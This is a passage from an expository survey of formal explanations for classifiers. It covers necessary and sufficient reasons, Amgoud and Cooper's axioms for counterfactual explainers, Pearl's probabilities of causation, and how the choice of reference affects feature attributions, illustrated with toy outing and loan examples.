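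| (mild, climbing), mountain | {temperature} and {activity} | temperature, activity | {temperature} and {activity} | none |
| (freezing, reading), cinema | {temperature} and {activity} | temperature, activity | none | none |
| (10, 10), accepted | {income, savings} | none | none | none |

All four definitions pick out the temperature for (hot, climbing), because the beach is recommended only in hot weather. For (mild, climbing), each feature is a sceptical necessary reason, since changing either one alone always rules out the mountain. Neither is a global necessary reason, because the mountain is also recommended to skiers in freezing weather.

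For (freezing, reading), the temperature and the activity are each a necessary feature and a necessary reason. But neither is a sceptical necessary reason, because a reader in mild weather and a climber in freezing weather both get the cinema.

The two features together are not a sceptical necessary reason either, because changing them to (mild, skiing) leaves the recommendation unchanged. The (mild, skiing) instance also rules out any global necessary reason, because it gets the cinema recommendation with neither freezing weather nor reading. Depending on the definition, it is therefore true to say either that both features were necessary for the recommendation or that nothing was.

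Darwiche and Hirth prove that when classifiers have only yes/no features, changing exactly one necessary feature always changes the decision, but changing two may not. One of their classifiers gives a positive decision when Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. If all three are true, each is a necessary feature, but changing X and Y together preserves the decision. When features can have more than two values, changing even one necessary feature can preserve the decision, as the change from freezing to mild does.

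Darwiche and Hirth also define "necessary reason", but differently from Darwiche and Ji two years later. They use the term for the set of all necessary features, but only if this set is also the decision's only sufficient reason. In that case, they say that the classifier made the decision "because" of that set. Under this definition, (freezing, reading) has one necessary reason containing both features, whereas under Darwiche and Ji's, each feature is a separate necessary reason. Luna has no necessary reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, because she has several sufficient reasons.

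### Which change works?

Amgoud and Cooper object that a CXp guarantees only that some change to its features would alter the decision, without specifying which change. They conclude that, except in special cases such as two-valued features, these explanations are "of no use to a human user". They direct this criticism at earlier work by Ignatiev and colleagues and by Liu and Lorini, but it applies equally to Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons. For example, if someone tells the friend that the temperature was necessary for the cinema recommendation, he may wait for milder weather and still get the cinema, because the explanation didn't specify which temperature would change the recommendation.

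Darwiche and Ji acknowledge the gap. They describe a necessary reason as a minimal part of the instance that is guaranteed to change the decision if someone alters it "properly". Their example is a school applicant with an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average, who failed both the essay and the interview. The school's program rejects the applicant, and there are three necessary reasons:

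- {interview}
- {SAT score, essay}
- {grade average, essay}

The interview, the essay and the SAT score each have only two values in this program, so each can change in only one way. Passing the interview would be enough for admission, and so would passing the essay with a higher SAT score. But the grade average can be low, medium or high, so it can change in two ways. Passing the essay would get the applicant in with a high average but not with a low one.

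They also explain why the word "necessary" fits when a change does not alter the decision. They call two decisions *congruent* if the values that the two instances share are enough to guarantee the class. With a low average and a passed essay, the applicant would still have a low SAT score and a failed interview, but these two facts alone do not guarantee rejection, so the new rejection has a different justification. If changing every feature in a necessary reason does not change the class, it always changes the justification, so the features are necessary for the original justification. This does not answer Amgoud and Cooper's objection, however, because the friend still ends up at the cinema.

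Still, "of no use" is too strong. The school applicant learns which results matter together and can probably guess that higher grades would help. The right change is harder to guess when the values have no obvious order, as with climbing, reading and skiing, or when the size of the change matters. The loan applicant at (4, 4) will know to raise her income, but she may raise it only to 5 and be refused again.

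Requiring every change to work solves this problem but often gives no explanation. Of the 55 applications that the loan rule refuses, only (0, 9) and (9, 0) have a sceptical necessary reason. Someone with savings of 9 and no income would get the loan with any other income. For the other 53 applicants, some change always fails. At (4, 4), for example, a lower income or lower savings would not help. A definition that covers so few refusals is a poor replacement for CXps, even if its answers are reliable. Other definitions allow degrees of necessity between "some change" and "every change".

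*A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) lets an explanation refer to a range of values instead of only the instance's own value. In its example, a program judges that Susan is susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. One necessary reason is {weight, blood type}. There are six ways to change both, since she could be underweight or of normal weight and have blood type B, AB or O. Only three of the six would change the judgement.

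A *general necessary reason* avoids this uncertainty. One for Susan is "she is overweight, or her blood type is A, B or AB". This becomes false only if she has blood type O and is either underweight or of normal weight, and both combinations change the judgement. Ji and Darwiche prove that general and ordinary reasons coincide when all features have two values.

General necessary reasons also provide the information that was missing from the smaller examples. For (freezing, reading), one is "it is not hot" and another is "the friend does not want to ski". The first is false only if the weather is hot, which leads to the beach, and the second is false only if he wants to ski, which leads to the mountain. For the applicant at (4, 4), one is "her income is at most 5". With savings of 4, any higher income would get her the loan, so she learns that she needs an income of at least 6.

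## Properties that no counterfactual explainer can combine

Every decision has a CXp, but a CXp may not show which change would alter the decision. Changing the features in a sceptical necessary reason alters the decision whatever the new values are, but most refused loan applicants don't have such a reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no definition can avoid this trade-off. They list nine properties that counterfactual explanations might have, show which of them conflict, and work out which kinds of explanation are still possible.

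Their results are about *explainers*, which take a classifier and an instance and return a possibly empty set of answers. Each answer is a list of feature values, such as "hot" or "mild and climbing", and does not have to mention every feature.

### The nine axioms

| Subject | Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Having an answer | Success | Every instance gets at least one answer. |
| | Non-Triviality | No answer is an empty list. |
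| | Equivalence | Instances of the same class get the same answers. |
| Old or new values | Feasibility | Every value in an answer belongs to the instance. |
| | Coreness | Every value in an answer belongs to all instances of the class. |
| | Novelty | No value in an answer belongs to the instance. |
| Changing the class | Sceptical Validity | Every instance that differs from the actual one in exactly the listed values has another class. |
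| | Weak Validity | Writing the listed values into the instance changes its class. |
| | Strong Validity | Every instance with the listed values has another class. |

The classifier recommends the beach for (hot, climbing). The answer "hot" satisfies Feasibility, and also Coreness, because the classifier recommends the beach only in hot weather. The answer "mild" satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity, because the classifier never recommends the beach in mild weather.

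Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness come from an earlier paper on explanations of whole classes, *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022). The other six axioms are new. Some axioms imply others. For example, Coreness implies Feasibility, and Strong Validity implies Weak Validity.

Nobody would want all nine properties in one explainer. Feasibility suits an explainer that tells people what to change, and Novelty suits one that tells them what to change it to. Equivalence makes sense only for explanations of a class, because two people the bank refused may need different advice.

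### From "if it were not" to "if it were"

A necessary reason completes the sentence "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different". Amgoud and Cooper call E a *sufficient reason* against the actual class if it completes the sentence "if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different". An ordinary sufficient reason (AXp) instead guarantees the actual class.

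When features have three or more values, one of the two sentences can be true while the other is false. For the friend who wants to read in freezing weather, the first sentence is false for "freezing", because mild weather would not have changed the recommendation. The second is true for "hot", which leaves only one temperature to consider.

Let v be the instance and c its class. The study defines three kinds of sufficient reason against c:

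- A *global sufficient reason* is a list E such that **for every** input x that contains E, x does not have class c.
- A *sceptical sufficient reason* is a global sufficient reason that shares no value with v.
- A *credulous sufficient reason* is a list E such that **there is** an input x without class c, and E consists of the values that x has and v lacks.

For (freezing, reading), the reasons against the cinema are:

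| Answer | Global | Sceptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | yes | yes | yes |
| hot and climbing | yes | yes | yes |
| hot and skiing | yes | yes | yes |
| mild and climbing | yes | yes | yes |
| hot and reading | yes | no | no |
| freezing and skiing | yes | no | no |
| skiing | no | no | yes |

Hot weather rules out the cinema for everyone. "Skiing" is a credulous reason, because it works only if the weather stays freezing. Adding "freezing" gives a global reason, but freezing is not a new value for this friend. In general, removing the values that the instance already has from any global reason leaves a credulous reason, and every credulous reason arises in this way.

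None of the definitions requires minimality, so "hot and climbing" counts even though "hot" is enough.

The applicant at (4, 4) has 66 credulous reasons against refusal, one for each application that the bank accepts. All but eight are also sceptical. The exceptions are an income of 6, 7, 8 or 9 alone and savings of 6, 7, 8 or 9 alone. For example, an income of 6 would get her the loan, but the bank would refuse someone with an income of 6 and savings of 3.

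The edit to (5, 5) is sceptical only because it specifies both features. A complete application has only one class, so no other case could break the guarantee. An explainer can therefore make its answers sceptical by changing every feature, but this makes them longer without revealing anything more about the rule.

### Two impossibility results

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy any of seven combinations of axioms for every classifier and every instance. One of these combinations is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. An explainer cannot always return a part of the instance such that every way of changing that part alters the class. For example, the instance (freezing, reading) has no sceptical necessary reason. "Freezing", "reading" and the two together can each change without altering the class, and the only other candidate is the empty list, which changes nothing.

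This conflict arises only when some feature has at least three values. If every feature has two values, CXps are sceptical necessary reasons. Every decision has a CXp, so in that case such an explainer exists.

Success, Novelty and Strong Validity conflict even with two values per feature. An explainer cannot always answer with wholly new values that exclude the class everywhere. Amgoud and Cooper have a small classifier that shows this:

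| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | c₁ |
| 0 | 1 | c₂ |
| 1 | 0 | c₂ |
| 1 | 1 | c₃ |

The class depends only on how many features are 1, so the instances (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have class c₂. For (0, 1), we could list the new value 1 for feature 1, the new value 0 for feature 2, or both. The instance (1, 0) matches all three lists, so none of them rules out c₂.

Dropping Strong Validity solves the problem, because the explainer can then return "feature 1 is 1", which works as long as feature 2 stays at 1. Dropping Novelty instead lets it return "both features are 1", which excludes c₂ but repeats a value the instance already has.

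The example also suggests a quick test for when each feature has two values. The instance with every feature flipped contains every possible list of new values, so a sceptical sufficient reason exists exactly when flipping every feature changes the class.

### What an explainer that always answers can promise

The remaining five conflicts are simpler:

- **Success, Non-Triviality, Coreness:** a class may have no value that all its instances share. The mountain is recommended to climbers in mild weather and to skiers in freezing weather.
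- **Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty:** a non-empty answer cannot be both part of the instance and wholly new.
- **Success, Feasibility, Weak Validity:** writing part of an instance into that instance changes nothing.
- **Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility:** the two mountain instances have no value in common, so they cannot share a non-empty answer that is part of both.
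- **Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty:** the values of a class may be exhausted. The applications that the bank accepts include every income and every savings figure from 0 to 10, so no value is new to all of them.

In 2022, Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already proved the conflict involving Coreness, using the example of a college that has no single reason common to all its rejections.

Success appears in all seven. An explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms, because it has no answers that could violate them. The theorem is therefore about the price of always having an answer. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that every combination they have not excluded is possible. An explainer that always gives a non-empty answer has three options:

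| Answers | Further axioms it can satisfy |
|---|---|
| part of the instance | Feasibility |
| wholly new values | Novelty, Weak Validity, Sceptical Validity |
| a mixture | Equivalence, Strong Validity, Weak Validity, Sceptical Validity |

The proof that the first row is possible uses an explainer that compares the explained instance with each instance of another class and returns the explained instance's values that differ. For (freezing, reading), its answers include "freezing" and "reading". The subset-minimal answers are the CXps, written with the explained instance's own values.

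CXps are therefore possible within the framework, but they are not one of its five types. The nine axioms include a weak and a strong version of the requirement that new values change the class, but only the strong version, Sceptical Validity, for values that belong to the instance. A tenth axiom could require that at least one way of changing the listed values changes the class. This axiom would be compatible with Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility, and would add a sixth type, the credulous necessary reason. So the number of types depends on the choice of axioms as well as the nature of counterfactuals.

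### Why new values never violate Sceptical Validity

Sceptical Validity appears in the last two rows because it holds vacuously, even though "skiing" does not guarantee a change of class. The axiom checks only instances that differ from the actual one in exactly the listed values, meaning that the actual instance has these values and the other lacks them. If the answer is "skiing", no such instances exist, because the friend wants to read and so does not have that value.

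A wrong answer can satisfy Sceptical Validity. "Mild" does, because the weather is not mild now, but mild weather would still leave the friend at the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove more generally that Novelty and Non-Triviality together imply Sceptical Validity. All five types of explainer in their comparison satisfy the axiom, but the two types of necessary reason are the only ones for which this shows that the answers work. Sceptical Validity is a real constraint only when combined with Feasibility.

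### What the representation theorems classify

A representation theorem matches a set of axioms with the explainers that satisfy it. There is one for each type of reason:

| Axioms | Every answer is a |
|---|---|
| Coreness, Non-Triviality | global necessary reason |
| Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | sceptical necessary reason |
| Strong Validity | global sufficient reason |
| Novelty, Strong Validity | sceptical sufficient reason |
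| Novelty, Weak Validity | credulous sufficient reason |

An explainer satisfies the axioms on the left exactly when every reason it returns is of the kind on the right. It may return all such reasons, some of them, or none. The 2022 paper has a stronger result for explanations of why a class was assigned, where exactly one explainer satisfies a set of four axioms.

Some of these theorems add little to the definitions. Strong Validity, for example, restates the definition of a global sufficient reason. The theorems are more useful for sorting existing methods. Nearly all the counterfactual generators that Amgoud and Cooper review, including those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, return credulous sufficient reasons, which guarantee that one particular edit works if everything else stays the same.

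Another theorem describes the credulous explainers that always return an answer. Each ranks all possible lists of values, with every credulous reason above everything else, and returns whatever ranks highest. One method may rank by the number of changed features and another by distance. The axioms give no basis for choosing among these rankings, so they cannot settle whether the bank should tell the applicant at (4, 4) about (6, 4), (4, 6) or (5, 5).

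CXps also join this family once we replace the features with new values that work. For (freezing, reading), they become "hot" and "skiing". (The paper lists only "hot", but its definition admits both.)

The classification describes ideal versions of the methods. A search that stops too early can return an edit that does not change the class, as Wachter and colleagues' method does for the loan rule when λ is 0.4. DiCE also rewards differences between its answers, so it does not simply return the nearest ones, although Amgoud and Cooper's general description of distance-based methods implies that it does. A method that considers only small or actionable changes may find no answer, which violates Success.

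Amgoud and Cooper count sceptical necessary reasons, global sufficient reasons and sceptical sufficient reasons as new. The two kinds of sufficient reason are new as explanations, but the idea behind them is familiar. A list that rules out the cinema for everyone guarantees the class "not the cinema", and Darwiche and Ji had already explained decisions by merging classes in this way.

### Checking and finding answers

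The types also differ in how much computation it takes to check them. Suppose the classifier is a logical formula with yes/no features. To check a proposed credulous sufficient reason or sceptical necessary reason, we run the classifier on one edited instance. Checking any of the other three types is co-NP-complete, because we have to rule out counterexamples among all the inputs the claim covers. When features have more than two values, checking a sceptical necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete too.

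The paper also claims that checking a subset-minimal edit is quick, but its proof tests only whether the edit changes the class, not whether a smaller set of features would be enough.

Finding a reason is NP-hard for every type except the sceptical sufficient reason, where it is enough to flip all the yes/no features. For credulous reasons, the hard part is finding any input of another class. A bank with one accepted application on file therefore already has a credulous reason for every applicant it refuses, though that reason may not be helpful.

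### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences" than sufficient reasons. They did not test this on people, but argue that people prefer short explanations and that a necessary reason covers many changes at once. For example, "if it had not been hot" covers both "if it had been mild" and "if it had been freezing".

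They cite other research for the preference itself. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, surveys findings on human reasoning and warns that some counterfactuals help people more than others. They also cite user tests of "group-counterfactuals", which explain several cases together. Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023) had described an earlier study of these in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*. Explaining a group of cases with one counterfactual may well be concise, but that is a different question from whether to use "if it were not" or "if it were" for a single case.

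The comparison of lengths also depends on whether we count redundant reasons. For (hot, climbing), the paper counts one global necessary reason, "hot", against eight global sufficient reasons. Six of the eight are complete rows of the table that contain a shorter reason, as "mild and climbing" contains "mild". If we keep only the minimal sufficient reasons, "mild" and "freezing" remain, and the comparison is one against two.

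The advantage grows with the number of values a feature can take. An applicant with savings of 9 and no income has the sceptical necessary reason "no income", which covers ten possible incomes. But "an income of at least 1" is just as short, covers the same ten, and gives her a target. Amgoud and Cooper's answers cannot contain ranges, so the sufficient reasons must list the ten incomes separately.

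A necessary reason can also be short because it omits something the person wants to know. A climber who is told that he was sent to the beach because it was hot does not learn that he would have been sent to the mountain in mild weather and to the cinema in freezing weather.

The condition "when they exist" also excludes many decisions. In the outing table, seven of the nine instances have a sceptical necessary reason, and the two that don't are the readers who get the cinema. Under the loan rule, only four of the 121 possible applications have such a reason.

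### Related work

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe their framework as the first axiomatic one for counterfactual explanations, though Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already used axioms to characterise global necessary reasons, which they described as counterfactual. *Ranking counterfactual explanations* (2025) had noted that researchers had proposed axioms for factual explanations but not for counterfactual ones. No reply to the 2026 study seems to have appeared yet.

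A similar impossibility arises in recourse. To advise applicants, a bank needs to know which features affect which, but the same data may fit several causal graphs. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) shows that there may be no action that works under all of them, even if one works under some. Suppose a bank looks only at savings, an applicant can change only her income, and the data fit both a graph where income affects savings and one where savings affect income. If income affects savings, a raise could get her the loan. If savings affect income, no raise will help, so the bank has no advice that works under both graphs.

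## Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

A feature is a CXp by itself if at least one change to it would alter the class, and a sceptical necessary reason if every change would. In most refusals, only some changes would. The applicant at (4, 4) has ten other possible incomes, and five of them (6 to 10) would have got her the loan. For an applicant at (0, 0), only an income of 10 would have worked. Income is a CXp for both applicants and a sceptical necessary reason for neither, so these definitions don't distinguish the two cases. They also treat all changes alike, although someone with an income of 4 is probably more likely to reach 6 than 10. Probabilities can represent both how many changes would work and how likely each one is.

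### Counting the changes that work

The simplest measure is the share of a feature's other values that would alter the class if nothing else changed. It treats the other values as equally likely. In the outing table, the shares for three instances are:

| Instance and class | Temperature | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| (hot, climbing), beach | 1 | 0 |
| (mild, climbing), mountain | 1 | 1 |
| (freezing, reading), cinema | 1/2 | 1/2 |

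For (freezing, reading), each feature scores 1/2 because only one of its two other values (hot or skiing) would change the recommendation.

A single feature is a CXp if its score is above 0, and a sceptical necessary reason if its score is 1. The first rule fails for larger sets. Changing both features of (freezing, reading) alters the class in three of the four possible combinations, but the pair is not a CXp, because changing only one feature can be enough to alter the class.

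This measure is only an illustration. The standard definitions, which Judea Pearl published in 1999, also account for how likely different cases are and what else a change would affect.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a cause X and an outcome Y, each of which either happens (1) or doesn't (0). Y₁ is the value Y would have if an intervention set X to 1, and Y₀ is the value Y would have if an intervention set X to 0.

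- **Probability of necessity:** PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Given that the cause and the outcome both happened, this is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Given that neither happened, this is the probability that the outcome would have happened with the cause.

A third quantity, the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, is P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0), the probability that the outcome would happen with the cause and not without it.

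Unlike PN, PS concerns cases where neither the cause nor the effect occurred. With freezing weather as the cause and the cinema as the effect, the outing table has four such rows: the three hot rows and (mild, climbing). If it were freezing instead, three of them would lead to the cinema, so PS is 3/4 if the rows are equally likely. The same calculation for reading gives 1/2.

The simple share and PN get their probabilities from different sources. If we know the whole instance and name one alternative, the classifier's output is fixed, so PN is either 0 or 1. For (freezing, reading), the PN of freezing is 1 if the alternative is hot and 0 if it is mild, and the share of 1/2 is the average. The share therefore assumes that the alternatives are equally likely and that changing one feature does not change the others. Pearl's variables have only one alternative value, and his probability reflects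 uncertainty about the case itself.

### What past decisions can reveal

Anyone who can run the bank's program can change an application and see what happens. Someone who has only records of past decisions may be unable to work out PN, even from a very large number of them. Suppose the bank accepts 80% of homeowners and 40% of tenants, and the two groups are otherwise alike. At least two explanations fit these figures:

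| Applicants the bank would accept | If owning never hurts | If owning hurts some |
|---|---|---|
| whether they own or rent | 40% | 20% |
| only if they own | 40% | 60% |
| only if they rent | 0% | 20% |
| in neither case | 20% | 0% |
| **PN of owning, for accepted homeowners** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

Tian and Pearl prove general bounds on these probabilities, and in this case the bounds are exactly 1/2 and 3/4. Under *monotonicity*, the assumption that owning a home never turns an acceptance into a refusal, PN must be 1/2.

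The same reasoning applies in court, where judges have often held a defendant responsible for an illness if exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk. If the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise comparable, PN is then above 1/2, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the illness. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds on PN.

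### Two versions of necessity

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) present a framework that covers logical, probabilistic and causal interpretations of necessity and sufficiency. They point out that two formulations of necessity are equivalent in logic but not in probability.

"Freezing weather is sufficient for the cinema" means "if it is freezing, the class is cinema". To claim that it is necessary, we can use the converse, "if the class is cinema, it is freezing", or the inverse, "if it is not freezing, the class is not cinema". In logic, the converse and the inverse are either both true or both false.

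The converse and the inverse can have different probabilities. In the outing table, two of the four cinema rows are freezing, so the converse has a probability of 1/2. Four of the six rows that are not freezing have a class other than cinema, so the inverse has a probability of 2/3. For hot weather and the beach, both probabilities are 1.

Watson and colleagues define necessity as the probability of the factor given the class, which is the converse. Pearl's definition uses the inverse and adds an intervention. In Watson and colleagues' framework, Pearl's PN is the *sufficiency* of the cause's absence for the outcome's absence. Pearl has no equivalent of their necessity, which they consider a limitation of his approach.

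But the converse can give a high score to a feature that makes no difference to the decision. If everyone in the bank's records is over 18, then so is everyone it accepted. Being over 18 therefore gets a necessity score of 1 even if the program never uses age, in which case Pearl's PN would be 0.

In this framework, the user chooses the probability distribution, called the *context*. If the context gives every possible input a nonzero probability, a factor has a sufficiency of 1 exactly when it guarantees the class, as a sufficient reason does. If the inputs come from a structural causal model, the scores include features' effects on one another.

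Their program, LENS, finds minimal factors whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. They compared it with Anchors, a popular method that explains a decision with an if-then rule. In 100 cases from German credit data, LENS always met a threshold of 0.9, while Anchors missed it in 14% of cases. But LENS checks every subset of features, which is impractical when there are many.

### Do the probabilities have to be causal?

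Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, insist on a causal reading of counterfactuals. Their system, LEWIS, adapts Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to automated decisions. For Maeve, who was refused a loan, LEWIS estimates a 28% chance that she would have been accepted if the loan had been for furniture. For Irrfan, who was accepted, it estimates a 53% chance that he would have been refused if his credit history had been worse.

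They call Maeve's 28% a sufficiency score and Irrfan's 53% a necessity score because they define both relative to approval. But Maeve's 28% is also the probability that her stated purpose, compared with furniture, was necessary for her *refusal*, so the name depends on which outcome we are explaining.

Galhotra and colleagues argue that methods based on correlation can mislead, and that a feature can matter even if the program never sees it. They cite an online shop that set prices according to how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Customers with lower incomes tended to live farther away, so the pricing discriminated against them without using income. LEWIS can give income a score if income affects where people live, whereas a CXp can contain only the program's own inputs.

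LEWIS needs representative data and a diagram of which attributes affect which, but not the full equations. It calculates exact scores if monotonicity holds and bounds otherwise. In tests on artificial data, its scores stayed within 5% of the true values when violations of monotonicity were moderate. Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes that nothing distorts the comparison between applicants. Its scores then measure correlation among similar people, and are causal only if that assumption and monotonicity both hold.

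Watson and colleagues object to the claim that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are misleading, arguing that many common uses are not causal. Both sides are partly right, because Maeve needs causal knowledge to plan a change in her circumstances, but not to find out how the program treats a different application.

### Testing feature attributions

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the features with the highest attribution scores were necessary or sufficient. They used two popular attribution methods: LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the instance, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values.

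Their theoretical measure of necessity is essentially the share of changes from the outing table. In practice, they used DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues to search for up to eight counterfactuals per case, changing only one highly ranked feature, and counted how many each method found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and checked how much harder counterfactuals were to find. They assumed that features do not affect one another.

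They ran the tests on 200 cases from each of three datasets. In the German credit data, changing any one of the top three features produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced nearly all of them. Sufficiency was close to zero in the German credit data and in a dataset on incomes. In the third dataset, on loans, the lender's credit grade dominated the rankings, but even its sufficiency was below 20% when they used DiCE.

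These results show that a high rank does not imply necessity or sufficiency, but the test put single features at a disadvantage. The German credit data has 20 features, so the test compared changing one feature with changing 17. The search also had to find different counterfactuals, and changing a yes/no feature alone can provide at most one of the eight because it has only one other value.

They also tested a model that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features. The rankings from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. The third-ranked feature was the nurse's urgency rating in about a quarter of cases.

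### How the reference changes the ranking

All these scores depend on what we compare the instance with, even when the instance and the classifier stay the same. For (freezing, reading), temperature and activity tie at 1/2 when all alternatives are equally likely. If mild weather is nine times as likely as hot weather, the score for temperature drops to 1/10 and activity ranks first. If hot weather is nine times as likely as mild, temperature scores 9/10 and ranks first.

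The choice of reference has a similar effect on Shapley values. For the total that the loan rule uses, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's figure minus the average in the reference group. These are the values for the applicant at (4, 4) with two different groups:

| Average income and savings in the reference group | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | −1 | −4 |
| 8 and 5 | −4 | −1 |

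Her savings seem to be the main problem when she is compared with the first group, and her income when she is compared with the second. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a similar effect in a simple three-variable model of atmospheric convection. Changing the reference markedly changed which variables looked important, and the paper warns that a variable may rank highly just because its value is far from the reference. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines how SHAP's results vary when the reference cases are a random sample. It recommends checking whether the top few features stay the same, because those are the ones people usually see.

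Even the ranking of attribution methods depends on the reference. A common test removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. The test has to replace the removed features with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement affects which method scores best.

Choosing a reference is similar to choosing a foil. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than accepted her, accepted applicants are a more natural reference group than everyone who applied. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses the instance's own counterfactuals as the reference. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, the resulting Shapley values are equivalent to a count of how often the counterfactuals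 change each feature.

### Recent applications

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* applies the probability of sufficiency to classifiers of celebrity photographs. It changes concepts such as hair colour rather than pixels, and an image generator edits the photograph to match. Among people without gray hair whom one classifier labelled young, gray hair would have changed the label with probability 0.318, compared with 0.002 for glasses. The probability for gray hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. The generator's images of gray hair were poorer, which may have affected the results.

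A second classifier labelled people as attractive or unattractive. For young women without makeup whom it labelled unattractive, adding makeup had a probability of sufficiency of 0.353 if the concepts were treated as independent. The probability was 0.410 in a causal model where makeup also affects how the nose and eyebrows look. The data and the causal diagram alone put it between 0.401 and 0.442, so the figure that assumed independence was too low.

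*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) defines the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for segments of a time series, and *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines them for whole regions of inputs and outputs.

Pearl's probabilities are sometimes undefined. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a bank refuses a loan to Bob, who has bad credit. His bad credit has a PN of 0.90 and his gender a PN of 0. The PS of his bad credit is 0.955 rather than 1 because the model makes an exception for 5% of men who fail the credit check. The PS of his gender is undefined because calculating it requires cases of women with bad credit who got the loan, and the model has none.

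## Contrast in explanations of image and language models

We can change an applicant's income by choosing another number from 0 to 10, but it is less obvious how to change a pixel, a word or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Researchers who want to know whether the trees in a photograph affect its label must replace them with something, such as black pixels, a blur or part of another picture. With text, they must choose whether to delete or replace a word. These choices affect which features an explanation contains.

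### Replacement values

Suppose we can only *mask* a feature, which means replacing it with one fixed value. For the refused applicant at (4, 4), call a set of features sufficient if the bank still refuses her when we mask everything else. Call it necessary if the bank accepts her when we mask that set alone. The minimal sets depend on the value we choose:

| Replacement value | Sufficient sets | Necessary sets |
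|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | none |
| 5 | {income} and {savings} | {income, savings} |
| 10 | {income, savings} | {income} and {savings} |

If masked features are set to 0, the bank refuses even the fully masked application, so nothing in her application was necessary for the refusal. If they are set to 5, masking one feature gives a total of 9 and masking both gives 10, so only the pair is necessary. Only setting them to 10 gives answers that match her sufficient reason and her CXps, because 10 is the value that most favours acceptance. Image classifiers generally have no such value.

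We could instead draw the replacement at random. Half of the other incomes would get her the loan, so whether her income counts as necessary depends on the threshold we set. Blurring part of an image replaces each pixel there with an average of its neighbours, which keeps colours and rough shapes. If a classifier recognises forests by their green colour, blacking out the trees may change the label even if blurring them does not.

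Methods for language models also differ in what they compare the prompt with. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt by how much less likely the response would be if that position could hold any token in the vocabulary. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares the original prompt with a masked one and divides the change in the response's score among the masked tokens.

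### Pertinent positives and negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented an early method for neural networks that defines a feature as absent when it takes a replacement value. The paper borrowed two terms from medicine and criminology. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal part of the input that is enough for the class. A *pertinent negative* is a minimal addition that must stay absent because it would change the class. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever (pertinent positives) but no sputum or chills (pertinent negatives) probably has flu rather than pneumonia. In a picture of a handwritten 3, a short line at the top is a pertinent negative, because adding it would turn the 3 into a 5.

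For handwritten digits, absence means a black pixel with the value 0. For colour pictures, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the median or most common pixel value. To find a pertinent negative for an input x, their method looks for the addition δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The term f shrinks as another class overtakes the original one, up to a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unrealistic inputs badly, so the last term penalises them. To find a pertinent positive, the method keeps only a part δ of the input, and f instead shrinks as the original class overtakes the others.

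A pertinent positive is weaker than a sufficient reason, which guarantees the class whatever the other features are. Pneumonia can also cause a cough, a cold and a fever, so these symptoms are enough to diagnose flu only if other symptoms are absent. For the applicant at (4, 4), with 0 as the background, the pertinent positive is empty, while her sufficient reason contains both features.

A pertinent negative is a nearest counterfactual when only additions are allowed. For the same applicant, and without the autoencoder term, the method would add 1 to both income and savings, giving (5, 5). None of the 66 accepted applications has a pertinent negative, because no addition leads to a refusal, but each has a nearest counterfactual with lower figures. The claim by Dhurandhar and colleagues that pertinent positives and negatives almost always exist is plausible for digits, where extra strokes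 can turn one into another, but not for rules under which more is always better.

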